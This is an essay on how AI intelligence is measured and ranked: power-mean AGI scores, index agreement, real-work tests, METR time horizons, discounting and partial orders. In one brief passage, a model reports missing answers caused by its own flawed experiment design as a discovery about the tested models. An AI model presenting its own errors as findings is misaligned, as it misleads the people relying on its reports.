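In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. According to Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), they took ten domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which builds on Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain gets a score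 from 0% to 100%, and the AGI score is the plain average of the ten. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 58%.

Even when domains are weighted equally, how much an ability counts depends on how the domains are divided. Three of the ten domains concern memory, so memory has 30% of the weight. If the theory treated them as one domain, leaving eight, memory would have 12.5%.

Fourati's objection is to the average itself. It lets strength in one domain make up for a complete lack of another, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. He argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, because a weakness in one, such as working memory, can limit what a system does with the rest. He therefore replaces the average with the power mean, which for scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ is

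M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*)/*n*)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, the power mean is the ordinary average. Lowering *p* makes low scores pull the result down further. At *p* = 0, where the formula doesn't apply, the power mean is defined as the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the model's lowest score, however high its other scores are.

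Suppose a specialist scores 90 in one domain and 30 in another, while a generalist scores 55 in both.

| Exponent *p* | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 55 |
| 0 | 52 | 55 |
| −1 | 45 | 55 |

The order flips when *p* is about 0.38. Both domains have the same weight throughout, and neither model's scores have changed.

Fourati avoids picking one exponent by averaging the result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This gives the specialist about 52 and the generalist 55. Averaging only from 0 to 1 would put the specialist ahead, about 56 to 55, so the ranking now depends on the range of exponents chosen. Hutter's time weights had the same feature, since they amounted to an average over all discount factors.

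GPT-5 scores 58% on the plain average and 24% on Fourati's measure, while GPT-4 scores 27% and 7%. GPT-5 is ahead on both, but its score is about twice GPT-4's on the plain average and more than three times GPT-4's on Fourati's measure.

A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. GPT-5 has one zero among its ten domain scores, for memory storage. Making the tiny number 1,000 times larger would multiply the geometric mean by the tenth root of 1,000, or about 2, raising it to 32% without any change in GPT-5 itself. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30%, its plain average would rise by 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

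As support, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and that these results are closer to the model's 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark's designers decide how hard to make it, and an easier set of puzzles would have matched the higher figure. The argument about bottlenecks is better, but it applies to some tasks more than others. Being unable to store memories severely limits a system as a long-term assistant but barely affects its ability to translate single sentences, yet the formula applies the same penalty in both cases.

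### How far separate indices agree

The choices behind each index would matter less if different indices ranked models in the same order. Krsteski and colleagues tested whether they do, using Messier, a collection of 923,158 results from 30 benchmarks for AI agents. They fitted a simpler version of Epoch's statistical model, in which each task has its own difficulty but all tasks have the same slope, and compared the resulting ranking with Epoch's. The rank correlation was 0.84 for the 74 models that appear in both. It was 0.85 when they compared programming tasks with Epoch's software index, and 0.84 for mathematics. Allowing slopes to vary barely changed the Messier ranking.

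If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.84 means that the two indices rank roughly 18% of model pairs in opposite orders, or about 470 of the 2,701 pairs among 74 models. For two halves of the ten-part human test in the previous section, the figure was about 19% of pairs.

Part of the agreement also comes from shared data, since both indices use results from GDPval, GSO, Humanity's Last Exam, OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified, among others. Including models from several different years makes the two rankings more similar too.

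Messier can also be used to test how scoring rules affect rankings. One of its benchmarks, HarveyAI-Lab, sets legal tasks with about 60 checks each, and an agent succeeds only if it passes every check. Agents succeeded in 0.17% of attempts. When Krsteski and colleagues gave partial credit for each check passed, the average score was 29%. The order of the agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.975 between the two rules. Only five agents took this benchmark. With five, swapping two adjacent agents would lower the correlation to 0.9, while a tie between them gives 0.975, so the stricter rule probably tied two agents that partial credit separated, without reversing any pair. Two other benchmarks gave correlations of 0.986 and 1. Krsteski and colleagues warn that these samples are too small to show how scoring rules affect rankings in general.

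### Tests of real work

Epoch has also compared its index with performance on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had about as much background information as a new employee and one attempt per task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work.

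A score of 65% does not mean that a model is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements it met may be the easier ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra planned an experiment with too low a limit on how much the tested models could write. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, and GPT-6 Astra reported the missing answers as a discovery about the models.

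These scores also depend on which tasks are included. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing it keeps the test focused on what models still can't do, but it also means Fable 5.1 gets no credit for making charts. If GPT-6 Astra was any worse at making charts, keeping the task would have put Fable 5.1 ahead.

In November Epoch tested the next versions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included the two at the top of the index, so leading the index doesn't guarantee acceptable work.

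One possible reason is that benchmarks, as Hong and colleagues point out, are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. In the October test, they found that models did better at clearly defined work than at work requiring judgement.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first in another test of professional work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law and quantitative trading. They chose fields where they expect the best models to have the most impact and left out others, such as government and real estate, regardless of their share of the economy. Although GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, they describe it as bad at software engineering.

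## How AI tests depend on time budgets and task length

A test of real work needs a time limit, and changing that limit can change who scores higher. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) documents one such case. The researchers set seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research engineering and collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. They then gave the same tasks to agents built on the public AI models of 2024.

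| Total time per task | Best agents' score compared with the experts' |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | Four times as high |
| 8 hours | Slightly lower |
| 32 hours | Half as high |

The agents would rank above the experts with a two-hour deadline but below them with an eight-hour one. Because the experts gained more from each extra hour, they resemble the explorer from the earlier sections, while the agents resemble the steady agent.

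### Long budgets made from short attempts

Wijk and colleagues built the longer time budgets from separate attempts and counted only the best result, a method called best-of-*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. For the experts, 32 hours means the best of four eight-hour attempts, usually by different people, rather than a single 32-hour attempt.

About 24% of the experts' attempts matched or beat a strong reference solution. If that rate held for every task and the attempts were independent, the best of four would do so with probability 1 − 0.76⁴, or about 67%. That improvement comes entirely from having more attempts to choose from, so it would appear even if no expert made any progress after the eighth hour.

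Best-of-*k* also favours erratic agents. Suppose one agent always scores 0.5 on a task, while another scores 1 in a fifth of its attempts and 0 in the rest. On a single attempt, the first agent averages 0.5 and the second 0.2. If the examiner keeps the best of four, the first agent still gets 0.5, but the second averages 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59. Counting only the best attempt makes sense when someone can easily tell which one it is, for example by timing programs to find the fastest, but picking the best of four research proposals may take nearly as much skill as writing one.

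The agents of 2024 are out of date. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses five of the seven tasks in its own tests and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. In a March 2026 note, METR compared two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 always passed one of the five tasks, and passed the other four 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of the time. Opus 4.6 passed those four 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% of the time. METR does not break these figures down by time budget, so they don't show at what deadline, if any, the experts would now overtake the model.

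### How the task time horizon works

METR's best-known measure, the task time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate it.

METR first works out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task's length is two hours. When there are no reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR used estimates for 29% of the 228 tasks in the version of its suite introduced in January 2026.

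Each AI model then tries each task several times. Each attempt has a limit on time and on how much text the model can process, and METR checks afterwards that the model had enough of both.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, the same S-shape that Epoch uses for its index. The predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. A model with *h* = 2 hours and β = 1 has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. Its 80% time horizon is therefore half an hour.

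METR also weights the tasks in its fit. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of four therefore counts twice as much as a task on its own, instead of the four times as much it would count if all tasks had equal weight.

### Whether the threshold changes the ranking

Someone who can check a model's work might accept a 50% chance of success, while someone who can't might want 80% or more. These two people could rank the same models differently. Suppose Model A has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.5, while Model B has a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 1. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which gives 7.5 minutes for A and 22.5 for B. Both models have a 57% chance of success on tasks of 67.5 minutes, so A has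 the longer horizon at any threshold below 57% and B has the longer horizon at any threshold above it.

In METR's 2025 results, which *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed on the forum LessWrong, the order of two models depended on the success threshold. At 50%, xAI's Grok 4 had a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes and OpenAI's o3 had 1 hour 32 minutes. At 80%, o3 shared the record of 20 minutes with Claude Opus 4, so Grok 4 must have been below that. The next model, GPT-5, led at both thresholds, with 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

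Horizons are much shorter at stricter success thresholds. On a single curve, o3's horizon is 92 minutes at 50%, 20 minutes at 80% and only about 35 seconds at 99%. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and the results would depend heavily on a few faulty tasks.

The swap between Grok 4 and o3 may not reflect any real difference in reliability. In its March note, METR tested how well different curves predict a model's results on families of tasks left out of the fit. Curves with the same slope for every model predicted best, apparently because fitting a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. With a common slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, and two models' curves never cross, so changing the threshold can't reverse a ranking.

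### What the hours measure

In a 50% time horizon of two hours, the two hours are the time people need for the task, used only as a measure of its difficulty. The model may work for much less time. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go. Unlike the effective horizon in discounting, the time horizon doesn't depend on how much late rewards count. Each attempt passes or fails when it ends, and a model that passes in ten minutes gets the same credit as one that takes several hours.

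METR measures task length only for work that has to be done as a whole. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier faults can understand.

Tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found this pattern throughout METR's data. If human time alone determined a model's chance of success and attempts were independent, a model would get the same result on every attempt at a task about 60% of the time. The actual figure is 83%. A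 model's failures on two-hour tasks are therefore mostly concentrated in particular tasks, and repeating the attempt will often not help.

The time a task takes people is a weaker predictor of its difficulty for AI outside software development. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on long tasks using ordinary computer programs. Of the tasks people would find hard, 76% were hard for the agents. But of the tasks people would find easy, 44% were hard for the agents and only 11% were easy. People read a screen without effort, so their working time barely reflects how hard that part of the task is for a model. On tasks like these, a model that plans well could still have a short horizon because it reads screens badly.

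### How much the choice of curve matters

When each model is fitted with its own slope, better results on short tasks can lower its horizon. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, although it occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR changed the model's results to a perfect record on all tasks under 15 minutes and fitted the curve again, the horizon fell to nine hours.

Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve also predicts more successes on very long tasks. The altered record is at least as good as the real one on every task and better on some, yet its 50% horizon is shorter, while its 80% horizon is almost twice as long, at more than two hours. Fixing the slope avoids this problem, because each extra success can then only move the whole curve towards longer tasks.

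METR also tried other curve shapes. Reasonable alternatives changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most lowered recent models' 50% horizons, and many raised their 80% horizons. Opus 4.6's horizons changed more than other models' because the suite had few tasks long enough to test it.

The choice of tasks affects the estimate more than the shape of the curve does. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of the few tasks from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can change the result. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5's estimate of about five hours is just below that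 range.

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In May it warned that the suite still couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the experts' estimates fall within a factor of four. People also worked under different rules. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the people whose attempts were timed for most of METR's longer tasks could use the web but not AI assistants, whereas the RE-Bench experts could use AI tools.

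Errors like these affect the horizons more than the rankings. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double, but the order of the models and the rate of progress would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with several kinds of error in the human times. An error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the horizons' doubling time never changed by more than 10%. It could change if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, but this possibility is untested.

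### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

METR's chart puts human time on a logarithmic scale, so every tenfold increase takes up the same space. The logistic curve is based on a similar assumption, that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They let difficulty rise with human time along any smooth curve that never falls, and fitted that curve together with the models' abilities.

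They found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rises roughly with the logarithm of human time outside this range. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of human time adds 0.1 points of difficulty within this range and 1 point above it. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so the first increase would require about 0.33 more points of ability and the second about 3.3.

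Nguyen and Fithian checked the new curves by splitting the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Two versions of their method both did better than a version of METR's with one common slope on all 12 measures of prediction error. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which are mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same.

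This correction changes the distances between models but not their order. All the models share the same curve from human time to difficulty, and the curve never falls, so a more able model always has a longer time horizon. Epoch's index has no natural unit for these distances. Human time provides one that is easy to understand, but it isn't uniform, because a minute of human work can correspond to different amounts of difficulty at different points on the scale.

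Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the fitted abilities without converting them to human time. After a simple rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. They conclude that METR's method may have been measuring general ability on its tasks rather than the length of task that a model can complete. The exponential growth that METR reports also appears in these abilities, though they are not measured in hours of human work.

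They warn that longer tasks might not follow the same line. The data stopped at about 30 hours, and difficulty could level off again or climb more steeply beyond that, so going from 30 hours to 300 might be easy or very hard.

### Longer tasks and slower feedback

In November 2026 METR published results on longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report by The Information cited in Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The length of task that leading models can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year.

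Human times are harder to establish for tasks this long. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the new tasks are *estimated* to take people far longer than the old ones. If these estimates are about as accurate as METR's earlier ones, a task listed at 40 hours might take anywhere from 10 to 160. A fourfold error equals two doublings, or about seven months of progress at the current rate, though errors on separate tasks partly cancel out.

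Time horizons on companies' own work are much shorter than METR-style estimates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons extrapolated from the same models' scores on Epoch's index. At the 80% threshold, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at METR's rate. Naam adds that the gap widened from June to October because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation predicts.

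Some of that gap may come from whose working time is used to measure task length. METR describes its times as those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. If a newcomer needs five hours for a job that an experienced employee does in one, a model that can just manage the job has a five-hour horizon based on the newcomer's time and a one-hour horizon based on the employee's. Real work is also messier than METR's original tasks, which had clear instructions and automatic marking, and the agents METR tested did worse on its messier tasks.

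METR's November tests included work that requires judgement. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another test, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

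One likely reason is how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each answer immediately, as it often can in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with the choice of a new research direction. Such tasks are also hard to test. If it takes a year to learn whether a choice was good, an examiner who needs results within weeks must either leave out that kind of task, which gives it no weight in the ranking, or rely on people's opinions of which choice looks best. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers who produced the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

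## Whose weighting should count

An examiner who needs results within weeks and someone planning a ten-year project may weight late success very differently. If they rank two agents in opposite orders, there may be no fact about which agent is more intelligent. Or the question may be incomplete until someone specifies a weighting, just as asking how fast a car is going is incomplete until someone specifies relative to what.

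The comparison with speed holds only in part. Measuring the cars on a road from a moving lorry instead of from the verge subtracts the same amount from every car's velocity, so the cars keep their order and anyone can convert one set of readings into the other. But an agent's score at a discount factor γ of 0.95 doesn't determine its score at 0.999, and changing γ can reverse the order of two agents. Even if the question specifies a weighting, each weighting gives a separate scale, and someone still has to choose which one counts. It could be the agent's own, an average of many, or one that the examiner announces in advance. The examiner could also rank two agents only when all reasonable weightings put them in the same order.

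### Judging each agent by its own goals

If how patient an agent is forms part of what it wants, marking it down for impatience seems unfair. The essay *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* similarly argues that it would be a mistake to call a machine stupid for producing few staples when it wants only to make paper clips. By the same reasoning, an agent that discounts at 0.95 should be scored at 0.95. Treating intelligence and patience as separate traits is plausible, since IQ and patience are only weakly related in people.

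Suppose the steady agent, which always earns 0.9, discounts future rewards with γ = 0.95, and the explorer, which averages 0.2 for 80 cycles and then earns 1.0, discounts them with γ = 0.999. Each agent uses the better of the two strategies under its own discount factor, but how the agents compare with each other depends on how someone writes down their scores.

| Way of scoring | Steady agent, γ = 0.95 | Explorer, γ = 0.999 |
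|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | 18 | 938 |
| Discounted average per cycle | 0.900 | 0.938 |
| Share of the best available score | 100% | 100% |

The agents' behaviour gives no reason to prefer one row over another. An agent makes the same choices if all its rewards are multiplied by ten, so its choices don't determine the size of its units. Economists have the same problem when they compare how satisfied two people are. Scoring each agent by its share of the best available score removes the units, but then any two agents that do as well as possible by their own standards tie, however easy those standards are.

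The goals that an agent is perfect at can be very easy. An agent that presses the same button forever is perfect at pressing that button, and every other pattern of behaviour is also perfect for some goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) avoids this problem by starting from a goal that the measurer proposes. In its example, a mouse moves left or right depending on where the cheese is. The method assumes that the mouse wants the cheese, works out how it should then behave, and measures how well this matches what it does, so the result is relative to the proposed goal.

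Another remedy is to give credit only when a goal is much simpler than the behaviour needed to achieve it. The score is the length in bits of the shortest program that does as well as the agent, minus the bits needed to describe the agent's goal and initial beliefs. The button presser scores about zero, because "press the button" describes both the goal and the behaviour. A good chess player could score much higher, because the rules of chess are much shorter than programs that play well at a reasonable speed.

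This gives agents with different goals a common unit. But a very short program can play perfect chess if it has unlimited time to search every possible game, so the measure must also count computing time. Someone has to decide how many bits to count for each second of computing. That choice could change which of two agents ranks higher if one's skill takes a long program to match and the other's takes a lot of computing.

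*Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* suggests instead scoring agents by how well they tend to achieve things that are useful for almost any goal, such as gathering energy. Very impatient agents would do badly because they would neglect this, so on this definition patience is partly a matter of intelligence rather than taste. The definition applies whether an agent aims to make paper clips or staples, but it doesn't set a deadline for gathering the energy. If the rewards in the table were units of stored energy, the steady agent would hold more until cycle 640 and the explorer would hold more afterwards.

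### The horizon for planning and the horizon for judging

Judging an agent by its own time preference requires finding out what that preference is. The agent's behaviour can be misleading, because an agent that cares about the long run may still plan with a short horizon, and may do better that way.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 0.6 now or follow one of ten long routes, each of which pays 1 or 0 with equal probability after ten steps. It has tried each route once and assumes each will pay the same again. At least one route has almost certainly paid 1. If the agent plans with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that route looks worth 0.90, so the agent takes it and gets 0.45 on average, judged with the same γ. If it plans with γ = 0.9, the route looks worth only 0.35, so it takes the 0.6. Planning with the lower γ gives a better result, even judged with γ = 0.99, because it offsets the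 agent's overestimate of the route.

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues explain this as overfitting, in which a learner mistakes accidents in its data for real patterns. They fix the rewards and count how many policies could be best under some set of rules for moving between states. When γ is 0, only one policy can be best, the one that always takes the highest immediate reward (assuming no ties). The number never falls as γ rises. In an environment with ten states and two actions, where some states offer less reward than others, it reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A lower γ can leave fewer candidates, which makes a planner less likely to pick a policy because of an accident in its data.

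Jiang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much an agent loses by planning with a model estimated from data. One part of the limit is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, which disappears as the planning γ approaches the judging γ. The other is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with the planning γ and shrinks as the agent gets more data. The direct evidence that a shorter horizon can be better comes from their simulations, because an upper limit doesn't prove it. They generated 1,000 random environments and judged every agent with γ = 0.99. When agents had 5 to 50 short recordings to learn from, the best planning γ averaged well below 0.99 and rose with the number of recordings.

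The same happened when the agent had an accurate model but too little computing time to use it fully. In a test problem whose episodes last hundreds of steps, a planner did best when it looked ahead a moderate distance, and the best distance increased as it ran more simulations.

A planning horizon can also be too short. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if a planner ignores everything beyond a certain step, its loss has no limit, because a reward just past that step can be arbitrarily large. According to *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026), lowering the discount factor is not feasible when a task is long and rewards are sparse. In a maze whose only reward is 50 steps away, a planner that looks 20 steps ahead rates all its options equally. Choosing a good planning horizon is therefore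 a skill, and the horizon used to judge performance defines the purpose of that skill.

*The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity* (Stevens and Stephens, 2010) describes an experiment on blue jays that Stephens and Anderson published in 2001. In one version, the jays chose between two food pellets after a short delay and four after a longer one, then waited for the next trial. In another, designed to resemble foraging, a jay always got two pellets after the short delay and could then either leave to start a new trial or stay for two more. The amounts and total times were the same in both versions, so a jay that cared only about its long-run food supply should have chosen the same way in each.

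If the wait between trials is 90 seconds and the delay is 5 seconds for the smaller meal and 60 for the larger, choosing the larger meal yields more food in the long run. A jay following a short-sighted rule would compare only how fast each option delivers the next food, counting from the moment of choice.

| Pellets per minute | Two pellets | Four pellets |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run rate in both versions | 1.26 | 1.60 |
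| Short-sighted rule, direct choice | 24 | 4 |
| Short-sighted rule, foraging version | 1.26 (leave) | 2.18 (stay) |

The rule fails in the direct choice because it ignores the 90-second wait. In the foraging version, a jay that leaves must sit through that wait before it eats again, so the rule counts it. This works for any numbers. If leaving yields *B*₁ pellets every *T* seconds and staying adds *B*₂ pellets in *t* seconds, staying is better in the long run when

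(*B*₁ + *B*₂)/(*T* + *t*) > *B*₁/*T*.

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves *B*₂/*t* > *B*₁/*T*, which is the short-sighted comparison.

The jays followed the long-run rate closely in the foraging version but only weakly in the direct choice. Stephens and Anderson thought the birds might be using the same short-sighted rule both times, but Stephens and McLinn (2003) tested this idea in *Choice and context*, and the results didn't support it. If the jays do use a single rule, it is probably more complex. The difference between the versions seems better established than its explanation. Carter, Pedersen and McCullough (2015), in *Reassessing intertemporal choice*, gave 379 students similar choices in two experiments, with 25 and 50 cents instead of pellets, and the students also chose better in the foraging format. Some impatience remains in foraging, though. *Rats exhibit similar biases in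 foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* reports that in most studies, animals of various species favour the reward at hand more than they should.

Someone who inferred a jay's time preference from the direct choice would conclude that it was very impatient, and would therefore score its choice of small meals as correct. The foraging version would suggest that the jay was much more patient. The agent's own weighting is hard to use as a standard if it seems to change with the layout of the cage.

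### Averaging over weightings

There is more than one way to weight all the discount factors equally, so averaging over them still involves a choice, even if it looks fairer than picking one. Suppose a measurer wants to treat effective horizons from 1 to 10,000 cycles evenly. The steady agent averages 0.90 however this is done, but the explorer's average depends on which quantity the measurer spreads the weight evenly over.

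| Spread evenly over | Explorer's average |
|---|---|
| Discount factors | 0.21 |
| Logarithms of the horizon | 0.57 |
| Horizons | 0.97 |

All three weightings in the table use the same range of horizons, but discount factors cluster at short horizons, as they did in Hutter's weights, while half of the horizons up to 10,000 are longer than 5,000. The explorer wins only when the measurer spreads the weight evenly over horizons. The range also matters. If the longest horizon were 1,000, the explorer would average about 0.81 and lose. Averaging the three results in the table would also be a choice of weights.

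Averaging makes sense when the weights describe how people will use the agents. Suppose a company has some jobs that last 100 cycles and others that last 2,000, and it must send the same agent to all of them. The steady agent earns 54 more on each short job and the explorer earns 136 more on each long one, so the explorer is the better choice if more than about 28% of jobs are long. The company can find the share of long jobs from its records. The resulting ranking is for its own jobs, and a company with different jobs may need the opposite one.

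### Telling the agent the parameter

The steady agent and the explorer each use one strategy whatever the horizon. An adaptable agent, given the discount factor γ, could take the steady 0.9 if γ is below 0.9983 and explore if it is higher. Its score would match the better of the two at every value of γ, so it would dominate both, even though neither dominates the other.

Engineers can build agents of this kind. *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (2026) describes how a system for managing type 2 diabetes could take the discount factor as an input, so nobody would have to retrain it for each new setting. A patient might want tight control of blood sugar before an important event and a more cautious approach at other times.

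An agent needs to do more than become more patient as γ rises to adapt well to it. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple environment where the left branch of a fork is best when γ is very small or very large, and the right branch is best in between. An agent that learned what to do at the two extremes and guessed the rest from them would choose the wrong branch for the values in between.

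Two adaptable agents can still swap ranks when γ changes. Suppose the "quick learner" can earn a steady 0.9 or explore for 80 cycles, as before, while the "high earner" can earn a steady 0.92 or explore for 160 cycles. Both average 0.2 while exploring and earn 1.0 afterwards, and both always choose the better option for the γ they are given.

| Effective horizon | Quick learner | High earner |
|---|---|---|
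| 100 cycles | 0.900 | 0.920 |
| 2,000 cycles | 0.969 | 0.938 |

They tie at a horizon of about 760 cycles. An agent that chose the best possible strategy at every setting would rank at least as high as both, but this doesn't determine which of the two ranks higher.

The adaptable agent's advantage over the fixed ones also depends on losing no reward while it adapts. If it went one cycle without reward while reading its instructions, it would score 0.855 at γ = 0.95, and the steady agent would beat it. Specialists can have a small advantage of this kind in the conditions they were built for, which is enough to prevent the adaptable agent from dominating them.

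The agent also has to understand the instruction and act on it. An examiner can tell a person, but not a blue jay, how long a test will last. In the discussion of *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, someone asks whether a machine that wants only paper clips can steer towards a world with few of them. The machine may be able to plan well enough and still refuse, so a low score on such a test could reflect unwillingness rather than a lack of ability.

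### Ranking only where weightings agree

The remaining answer is to accept that some pairs have no ranking, and to place one agent above another only if it dominates under all reasonable weightings, as in time dominance. Every partial order consists of the comparisons shared by some set of complete orders, so the examiner can keep all the complete rankings and report only the comparisons they share. The two adaptable agents in the table would have no ranking relative to each other, but both would rank above a third that earned a steady 0.85 and needed 200 cycles to explore.

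The examiner still has to decide which weightings are reasonable. If a ranking had to hold in every computable environment, no two agents that ever act differently could be ranked, so some restriction is necessary. Choosing a set of reasonable weightings is easier to defend than choosing exact weights, because people can often agree on a range, as with discount rates for investment projects.

### The dispute over the linear picture

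Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any way of reducing intelligence to a single quantity involves arbitrary choices. They imagine someone who sorts all tasks into types, weights the types, and combines the scores with a formula that penalises any system hopeless at something important. One such model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there would always be another, about as plausible, that gave a very different result. They think using humans as the standard doesn't help, because people can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and a different species might consider such abilities basic.

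The plain average of ten domains gave GPT-5 58%, and Fourati's alternative gave it 24%. The two measures are a real example of Models X and Y, yet both rank GPT-5 above GPT-4. Rival measures can disagree about every number and still agree about which of two systems is ahead, so the argument rules out a single numerical scale but not every ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They also quote Bostrom's 2014 statement that the best AI was far below humans "on any reasonable metric" of general intellectual ability. Both claims require only a partial order, in which one system ranks above another when reasonable weightings agree.

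The blogger Scott Alexander had defended this looser kind of comparison two and a half years earlier, in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He compares intelligence to strength. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at lifting, boxing, gripping and nearly everything else people mean by the word. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no objective answer, since one might win at boxing and the other at lifting. Likewise, Einstein is smarter than a toddler, but there may be no objective answer to whether he is smarter than Beethoven.

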